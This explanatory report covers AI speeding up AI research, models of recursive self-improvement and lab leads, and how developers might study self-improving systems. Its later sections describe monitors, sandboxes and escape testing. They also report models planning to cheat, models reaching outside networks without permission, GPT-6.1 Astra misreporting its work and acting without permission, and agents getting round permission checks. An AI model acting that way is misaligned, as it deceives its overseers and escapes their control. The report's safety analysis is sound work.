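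When METR included models from all developers, however, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent speed is catching up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR does not settle which explanation is right, and the two have quite different implications for a rival trying to judge Anthropic's lead.

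Faster AI progress also doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Around the same time, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model). He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

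METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it saw. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% estimate of AI's share is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR can calculate a growth rate from scores, but to estimate AI's share it has to imagine how the same company would have done without its models.

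Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's word for much of this, and METR says the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

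### Did Anthropic and METR disagree?

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still reported no sustained doubling, and the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5. Two months later METR estimated a speedup of about 2.

Both statements could be true, partly because METR and Anthropic were measuring different things. METR's figure covers improvement from every cause, while Anthropic was describing only AI's contribution. If models are improving twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would raise the rate to 1.8 times what it was, which is still less than double. METR also had data on newer models.

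However, Anthropic was less certain in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report put the central estimate of the acceleration just under two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

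The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration now appears to have been crossed. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, a company can defend a figure above or below 2, and it has an obvious interest in reporting the lower one.

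Even a true doubling is far from full recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to Reuters in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It saw signs that such contributions would matter more soon, and no convincing evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that last finding, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. In one of METR's *Notes*, Cunningham and colleagues took up the separate question of whether faster research would sustain itself.

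### What researchers expected in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and what could go wrong.

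Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were not a representative sample of the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops and personal contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The figure shows that concern is common among researchers who have thought about the problem, including some who build these systems.

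Most participants expected AI to move from assistance to supervised research and then to running whole research cycles. Their predictions diverged after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models and internal results, but they also work among colleagues who expect rapid progress, for employers who raise money on that expectation. METR's results favour the company researchers on whether research would speed up at all, but a doubling is far short of explosive growth, so the academics could still be right to doubt that it will happen.

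Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve for internal use more and more of the systems that are good at coding or research. The usual reason was that selling such a system would help competitors, and ten participants mentioned that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need revenue to show investors.

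### The contenders and their dates

Field and colleagues count five companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is a newer contender. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This is less than Anthropic's 80%, but the companies may not count in the same way (one might include every suggestion that an engineer accepts, the other only code that an agent wrote). Musk has said that each xAI model helps to build the next, but not how much this speeds up the work. METR has measured only Anthropic from the inside, so outsiders can't say with much confidence whether the other companies are ahead of it or behind.

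The best-known date is OpenAI's target of March 2028 for its automated AI researcher. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards this target. It also competes for staff and investors, which gives it reasons to choose an early date.

Anthropic expects models to handle tasks in 2027 that would take a person several weeks, based on the trend in the length of tasks they can complete. METR estimates how long a task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length has been doubling roughly every four months, and for Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours. At the same pace, it would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, after about another 13 months. But succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks, and Mythos Preview was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

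In the spring Todd thought it was too early to tell, but he later projected Anthropic's automation index forward. Mowshowitz quotes his projection that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The index covered only six months when Anthropic published it, and the last part of the work to be automated may well be the hardest. Both projections assume that nobody slows down, although OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work during 2026. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wrote on 30 November that models could become able to build their successors alone "in the near future", but he gave no year.

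Progress could also stall. Anthropic concedes that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that chips or electricity could run short, but it thinks a stall unlikely because none of its measures has yet levelled off. If METR's central estimate is right, some well-informed people have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's upper figure is still within the range that METR would not find surprising.

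## Whether a small lead grows or disappears

If AI is speeding up AI research, the leading company has the best research tool, but its lead in time need not grow, because its rivals will have an equally good tool a few months later. Suppose that two developers follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The follower then stays three months behind, however fast they both go, but how much more the leader can do than the follower at any given time can change.

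### The same three months on different curves

Suppose capability is measured by something that can double, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead is three-quarters of a doubling. The leader is therefore 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, times as capable as the follower, and will still be 1.68 times as capable in five years.

Now suppose that the system does its own research, and that the speed of improvement rises with the square of capability:

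dA/dt = A²

Here t is the time in years. The solution is A = 1 ÷ (T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before T, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, but it can still describe growth up to that point. If T is 2 for the leader and 2.25 for the follower, the leader starts out 1.125 times as capable. The ratio rises to 1.25 after one year, 3.5 after 1.9 years and 26 after 1.99 years, although the follower stays three months behind throughout.

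A lead can also fade. If capability starts at zero and rises by the same amount every month, a developer that starts three months before its rival is a third more capable after its own first year, but only 5% more capable after its fifth.

On all three curves, a leader that stops to study its system has three months before the follower catches up. But the curves differ greatly in how far the leader falls behind if it studies for too long. On the doubling curve, an extra week leaves it about 4% less capable than the follower. On the explosive curve, if the leader stops after 1.99 years, the follower catches up three months later, and less than four days after that the follower's capability goes off the top of the chart. A leader on that curve would have to estimate its study time almost to the day.

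Each day the leader studies its system instead of advancing it shortens the lead by more than a day only if the follower is progressing faster than the leader did at the same stage. The follower might be faster because it has more chips or because it has learned something from the leader.

### What makes the ratio widen

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a single number that decides which kind of curve AI research is on. It works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

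R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small improvement in an AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing reduced the effect. Some of the gain is usually lost during testing, training and deployment, so Burtsev multiplies a by χ (chi), the fraction that reaches the next model. He then divides by σ (sigma), the rate at which further improvements become harder to find.

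Suppose that a is 2 and σ is 1. A company that loses 40% of the potential gain because its staff can't review the AI's work fast enough has a χ of 0.6 and an R of 1.2. A company that loses 60% has an R of 0.8. The same model could therefore set off an acceleration at the first company but not the second.

The effect of a small improvement, like a small lead, grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and dies away when R is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, so a gap on his scale corresponds to a ratio between two developers. This ratio stays constant when R is exactly 1, as on the doubling curve, grows when R is higher, and shrinks when R is lower.

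In the simplest version of the model, extra researchers and chips speed up progress without changing R, because the company also uses up the easy ideas faster. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that R has passed 1. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that the main cause was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He could be right about the cause even if R was still below 1.

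The length of the development cycle matters too. Burtsev writes τ (tau) for the time an improvement takes to produce better research. A small advantage can't grow faster than ln R ÷ τ, where ln is the natural logarithm, however many chips a company has. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a 5% advantage needs at least ten months to become a 10% advantage. A three-month cycle would halve that minimum to about five months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 8%, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it by half.

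To show the effect of R, Burtsev simulated a developer that starts in 2026 with a six-month cycle. He set today's capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1. He tuned the version without feedback so that AGI arrives in 2050, roughly when expert surveys predict it, and then changed only the recursive gain. The third column below is calculated from his formula and values.

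| Scenario | Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Temporary take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

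These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev says that no direct evidence yet establishes the recursive gain or the rate at which research gets harder, and he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The rows are still useful for comparison. Without feedback, a three-month lead is a tiny fraction of the 72 years between AGI and superintelligence. In the last row, it is more than half of the interval, so a follower on the same path would reach AGI when the leader was only about ten weeks from superintelligence.

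R also falls again in every scenario with feedback, because the developer runs out of improvements. Improvements become harder for the leader first, and the follower then closes much of the gap in capability. By then the leader may have used its advantage to gain something more lasting, which is the worry behind Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. A scientific breakthrough could also make more improvements possible and start the process again.

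### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a very similar condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and try to estimate the values in it. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

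The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Epoch AI's data put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. To meet the condition, each additional point on Epoch's capability index would have to increase a company's research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

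Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of 9% a point by spreading the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower. On this estimate, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

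Different inputs could reverse the answer. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, of a tenfold gain each year across the whole process of building a model. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is enough. In the other direction, a fourfold gain for the staff would mean a smaller gain for the research as a whole. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies ought to measure than for showing whether they are above the threshold.

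An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems may become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at everything else. A leader could then pull far ahead on the work that drives self-improvement without gaining a similar advantage in business or politics. The acceleration might also be brief. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no researcher can more than double its speed. The follower will find the same improvement later, and the leader will have nothing more to gain from speeding up that code.

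### Can software do it without more chips?

Chips take a long time to make and install, so a rival can see a large expansion coming and order chips of its own. Software can change much faster. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own algorithms on the chips their developer already has. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for taking this possibility seriously in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023.

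He imagined one AI researcher that writes three papers in three months and learns in that time to run on half the computing power. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes four papers, the two finish in two months, so progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. Progress therefore slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

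Davidson cited an Epoch AI analysis of image-recognition software that put the increase at slightly less than double, just inside the accelerating range. He warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply to AGI. He added that even a process that eventually fizzles could go through a period of progress ten times as fast as today's. Ten years of improvements to training algorithms in one year would make them about 10,000 times more efficient. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4, but the starting point would be a system that could already do all of a leading company's research.

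The months it can take to train a new model don't necessarily rule out such rapid progress. Davidson argued that a company with a 10,000-fold improvement could train for one month instead of three and still keep a 3,333-fold improvement. Many other gains, such as better tools and prompts, don't require training a new model from scratch.

Davidson thought the need for experiments was the best objection. Machine learning is an experimental science, and a million AI researchers who share one set of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. On an extreme version of this view, no amount of extra thinking could make progress more than two or three times as fast. He answered that abundant AI labour could get more out of the same chips by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the answer is clear, and analysing the results more carefully. These suggestions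 are reasonable, but they all work by reducing waste, so the gains are limited by how much waste a company has to begin with.

Later evidence has made the objection harder to dismiss. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. They also cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for pre-training had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If new ideas help mainly in bigger training runs, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually gain little from better algorithms. But researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to have more chips each year, and they might look for other methods if they expected no more chips. Whitfill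 and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before also leaves this question open, because a doubling is consistent with both the view that bottlenecks will cap the speed-up at two or three times and the early part of a much larger acceleration.

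The answer affects who keeps a lead. If software is enough, the first developer to get R above 1 can pull away from the others before they can buy more chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, having the most chips matters more than having the best model first, and a well-equipped follower could overtake the leader.

Money can also widen a lead, though more slowly than software feedback. Davidson and three co-authors published a general theory in April 2026 that includes this loop: better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same loop works inside a single company, through its revenue. A leader can therefore use a few months' advantage to buy more chips, even if software feedback dies out. But it has to sell its models to earn that revenue, and rivals can learn from the models it sells.

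### How a follower catches up

We have assumed so far that the follower has to find everything out for itself. In practice, it can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, train on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself.

A published paper saves the follower the work of making the discovery and, often more usefully, the work of trying all the ideas that failed. Even without a paper, it helps to know that a rival's approach worked, because the follower can then devote its chips to that approach with some confidence. Employees who change companies take their knowledge with them, even if they leave every file behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also lists parties in San Francisco as a place where ideas leak.

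Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending the leader's model enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. American officials and developers have accused Chinese companies of this, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of it. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning, which would be particularly useful as training material.

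ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. The term covers all these channels, plus buying the same specialised datasets and practice tasks after the leader has shown that they work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be about twice as far behind, 13 to 14 months, without drafting.

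Self-improvement could make drafting far more powerful, because the leader's product would itself be able to do AI research. A company might use its first model to build a second, and the second to build a third, which it then releases. A rival could pay for access to the third model and use it to develop a fourth, skipping two generations and most of their cost. If the leader started on its own fourth model only when it released the third, the rival would begin that generation almost level with it.

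But the leader doesn't have to release the third model. It can keep its best system for internal use and sell something weaker, as most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do. It could also sell a model that is very good at one narrow job, limit how much work any customer can ask for, or sell only what the model makes. How long it keeps the model to itself then becomes an important part of its lead.

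Even after the release, the rival could pay to use the leader's model for research but would not have the leader's laboratory. But no developer that needs revenue can hold its models back indefinitely, and if two leaders are close, each has to worry that customers will go to whichever releases first.

Theft would defeat this strategy. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on their own chips without the owner's knowledge or limits. An internal model that is two generations ahead of anything on sale is also more valuable to steal. A developer that stops to study a badly protected system may therefore have no lead left when it finishes.

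Because of leakage, delaying a model's release sacrifices less of a lead than it seems to. Suppose that American companies keep building at the same speed but test each model for an extra six months before selling it. Chinese developers would then have older models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects such a delay to preserve the true gap, and perhaps even widen it. The public gap would look smaller because the best American models would be unreleased. A developer that keeps using the model for research during the delay may lose sales without losing much of its lead, but this kind of delay doesn't slow the self-improvement loop.

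### When everyone learns from everyone else

Burtsev's model can also handle several developers at once. Each has its own R and gains something from the others' improvements. Together they can amplify improvements even if none could do so alone.

Suppose two identical developers each have an R of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from their rival's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they reach 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both do. The gap between them depends on the difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Because this is below 1, the gap shrinks even as both developers speed up. If each had an R of 1.2 from its own work and still gained 0.3 from its rival's, either could accelerate alone, but the difference would be 0.9 and the gap would still close. In this simplified case, a small lead grows only when a developer's R from its own work exceeds what it gains from its rival by more than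 1.

Burtsev simulated three larger networks. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts at an R of exactly 1 with a development cycle of about three and a half months. The second is an open ecosystem, in which no developer reaches an R of 1 alone but improvements spread easily. Its members put in 20% less effort than the closed laboratories and have six-month cycles. The third is global competition between blocs, which put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories, share unevenly and have one-year cycles. The times below are for the first developer to get there.

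| Network | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

Burtsev again chose the parameters for illustration. He also changed the amount of sharing, the effort and the cycle length together, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from sharing. Still, the open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest even though it makes the least effort, which shows that sharing can matter more than spending in a model of this kind.

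Publishing a discovery can hurt a developer that wants time to study its systems, by reducing its lead and by speeding up the arrival of the systems that most need study. Secrecy avoids both effects, but it may make rivals more suspicious.

### How large the leads are

Most of the available figures compare the United States with China. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the best American models "at least several months ahead" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's figure of six to seven months is consistent with this. NDTV reports that the gap has continuously narrowed despite American restrictions on chips.

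Anthropic argues that China has stayed this close mainly through talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls on chips. It thinks the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping the distillation. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months without drafting is near the bottom of that range, though Anthropic's estimate also assumes tighter limits on chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, so ChinaTalk's similar figure lends its estimate some useful support.

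The difference in chips is much larger than the difference in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects this to matter more as AI does more research, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The experiment bottleneck would then favour the leader. But if Davidson is right that clever software can make up for scarce chips, the American advantage is less secure than Anthropic suggests.

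A lead of six and a half months is about 200 days. If the leading American developer stopped completely for 42 days with each of its next four models, and China kept to its usual speed, about a month of the lead would remain. The lead could shrink by less than this, because China would have fewer new models to copy. It could shrink by more if a Chinese developer had passed the point at which its own research speeds up further research. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

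Leads between American companies are harder to judge from outside, because each company may be using its best model only internally. METR's figures don't show whether Anthropic is extending a lead or catching up.

By a rough estimate, a three-month lead is worth at least two and a half points to an American company today, since Anthropic gained the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 in less than 19 months. If each point makes research 9% more productive, which is probably an overestimate, the leader's research would be about a quarter more productive than that of an otherwise identical rival using models three months older. That is a useful advantage, but a rival could make up for it with more chips or better researchers. It could no longer do so if the gain per point rose well above the 15% threshold.

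## What careful study of a self-improving system takes

How long careful study takes depends on what it has to establish. OpenAI's position is that people should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. To meet that condition, a developer has to find out whether its current model is safe to use for research and whether the models that model helps build will be safe too.

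Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings its own complex behaviour.

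These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so a developer would need a separate argument for internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers.

These proposals and academic work on self-improving systems together suggest a programme. The developer freezes a model, tests it before anyone uses it internally, examines its internals and behaviour, and limits what it can access. It then gives the model one bounded research task and checks the successor for inherited faults before starting again.

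### Freezing and testing the model

To freeze a model, the developer saves a copy with its memory, tools and instructions and stops changing it. Otherwise two tests a week apart may measure two different systems. The frozen copy is also a useful control. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend comparing it with an identical copy that keeps updating itself:

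effect of updating = average risk of the updating copy − average risk of the frozen copy

Suppose one copy of a system goes through ten rounds of updates while another stays frozen, and the updated copy then gets around a permission check in 6% of tests and the frozen copy in 2%. If both copies faced the same tasks and the same judge scored them, the updates account for about four of the six percentage points, but the comparison can't show what an eleventh round will do.

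Tests before internal use are good at finding faults but much worse at ruling them out. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests resemble the work it will do, we can be 95% confident only that it will fail less than about once in 1,000 attempts. If a company's staff gave it 100,000 tasks a week, it could still fail 100 times a week.

OpenAI found in the summer of 2026 that its tests did not resemble real work closely enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the earlier tests had missed, so the company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and later restored limited access. Improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length and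 variety of real tasks. That is sensible, but it slows study as models improve, because a realistic test of a week's work may take a long time to run.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI suggests that developers track how often this happens and set thresholds that block further training. But developers can count only the cases they detect. If a model stopped mentioning in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, the count would fall even if the model still recognised tests as often.

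### Looking inside the model and limiting its reach

Researchers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works, as well as its answers. In this reasoning, the model sometimes states outright that it intends to cheat. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to leave out its plans.

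Researchers can also look at the network's internal activity. OpenAI runs classifiers on that activity at every token (a word or part of a word), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

These methods can catch misconduct that a final answer would hide, but a clean result is weaker evidence because a classifier finds patterns like those its makers trained it to find. Gong and colleagues also cite work showing that several overlapping features inside a network contribute to its refusal of harmful requests. If dangerous tendencies are spread out in the same way, researchers may remove one part of a fault and leave the rest. OpenAI also finds this work getting harder as capabilities increase, according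 to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The developer has to limit what a model can reach before the first test begins. During 2026, AI systems in training or under test reached outside networks without permission, and Amodei acknowledges that this happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An experiment on a capable model can therefore affect people who never agreed to take part. The developer cannot rely on the model to behave well, and has to design the containment on the assumption that the model may attack it.

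OpenAI now thinks the responsible course is to train frontier models without live internet access. It puts them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) inside virtual machines, on a cluster cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors the models, because it decided not to rely on sandboxes alone.

All of this takes time and chips. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says that its stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. A realistic estimate of study time has to include the time needed to set up monitoring and security.

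A failed escape attempt shows that today's models could not get out of a sealed environment, but a more capable successor might. Good behaviour in such an environment also does not show how a model would behave with real access. The more tightly researchers seal the environment, the less it resembles ordinary work, and the more easily the model may recognise it as a test.

### One research task, then a check of the successor

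After these checks, the developer gives the model one AI research task and decides what it may change. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent may propose new skills for itself but may not alter the security tests or expand its own permissions. The proposed change stays outside the working system until someone has tested it. Someone other than the proposer must approve it, and the change must not be able to replace the approver.

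A bounded task shows how the model behaves when it can influence another model, which no question-and-answer test can show. It reveals less about how the model would behave in a full research programme, where it would also choose the questions. A successful experiment also advances capability. If the task is to train a network more cheaply, success gives the developer a cheaper way to train networks, whatever it learns about safety. Starting small limits this gain but doesn't eliminate it, because a company learns from small runs how to do larger ones. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run and gathered evidence about behaviour and safeguards from smaller ones.

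A careful study also covers the system's successors. Gong and colleagues use the term "evolutionary safety" for the study of how safety properties survive, weaken or recover as systems build on their own improvements. They compare two coding agents that find the same unsafe way around a permission check. The first keeps no record of it. The second saves the trick as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it again, and a later model learns it by training on records of that work.

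Their taxonomy identifies five places where changes that affect safety can persist or spread:

| Domain | What it includes | How a fault could last |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent agent state | Memories, skills, tools and workflows | An agent saves an unsafe shortcut as a general skill |
| Model state | The numbers that training adjusts | Further training improves performance but weakens refusals |
| Evaluation and feedback | Graders, and the tasks a system learns from | A grader rewards finished work and overlooks broken permissions |
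| Computational substrate | Hardware and the basic systems that run the model | A repaired chip design works but has weaker access control, and engineers reuse it |
| Meta-level updates and co-evolution | The procedure for making and approving changes, and systems that adapt to one another | A revised approval procedure skips the security check |

Faults in the last row can be the most serious, because one bad change to the approval procedure can let through many others. The taxonomy lists where to look for faults, but Gong and colleagues do not estimate how often each kind occurs.

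They also list six ways the trouble can appear. A system's priorities may drift from what people intended. Errors may build on earlier errors, bad information may contaminate stored experience, and a safeguard may weaken while performance improves. The evaluator's standards may shift, or it may keep selecting the wrong updates. Descendants may inherit an unsafe tendency. One update can cause several of these problems at once, and some may appear only in later versions.

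Testing only the newest version would miss much of this. Researchers also need to compare each version with the one before, follow risks over a long series of updates, and trace them through the family of systems built from the same materials. They should keep the rejected candidates too, so that they can calculate how much risk the selection procedure adds. Suppose a model proposes two changes, one leading to harmful actions in 10% of tests and the other in 30%. If the procedure always picks the second because it performs better, selection adds ten percentage points of risk to the average of 20%.

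To test whether a system has absorbed a fault, researchers can deliberately introduce a harmless version, let the system update, and then remove the original source. If the behaviour continues, the system has absorbed it. Tracing how faults are inherited is harder. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which a model passed on a trait through training data that did not visibly express it, so reading the data may not reveal the trait. And if two descendants share a fault, they may have inherited it, but a common flaw in their training could explain it just as well.

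The developer repeats the process only after that, and small gaps in the checks add up. If each round has a 2% chance of approving a successor with a serious fault, the chance of approving at least one over ten rounds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Over thirty rounds it is about 45%. The risk would be higher if a faulty model helped to check its own successor. Gong and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether changes that are safe one at a time stay safe in combination.

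### Why the results go out of date

A developer can replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI decided against releasing its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. At that speed, OpenAI could have moved on to a fourth or fifth model by the time a four-month study of the first one ended.

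That would matter less if findings about one model carried over to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI caught this because it tested the new model afresh instead of relying on its results for GPT-6 Astra.

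The assessors could do some of their work in advance by studying the training process, which changes less than the models do. Apollo plans to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke models to subvert them, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The first and last could remain useful for later models if OpenAI keeps its methods much the same, but a self-improving system is meant to change those methods.

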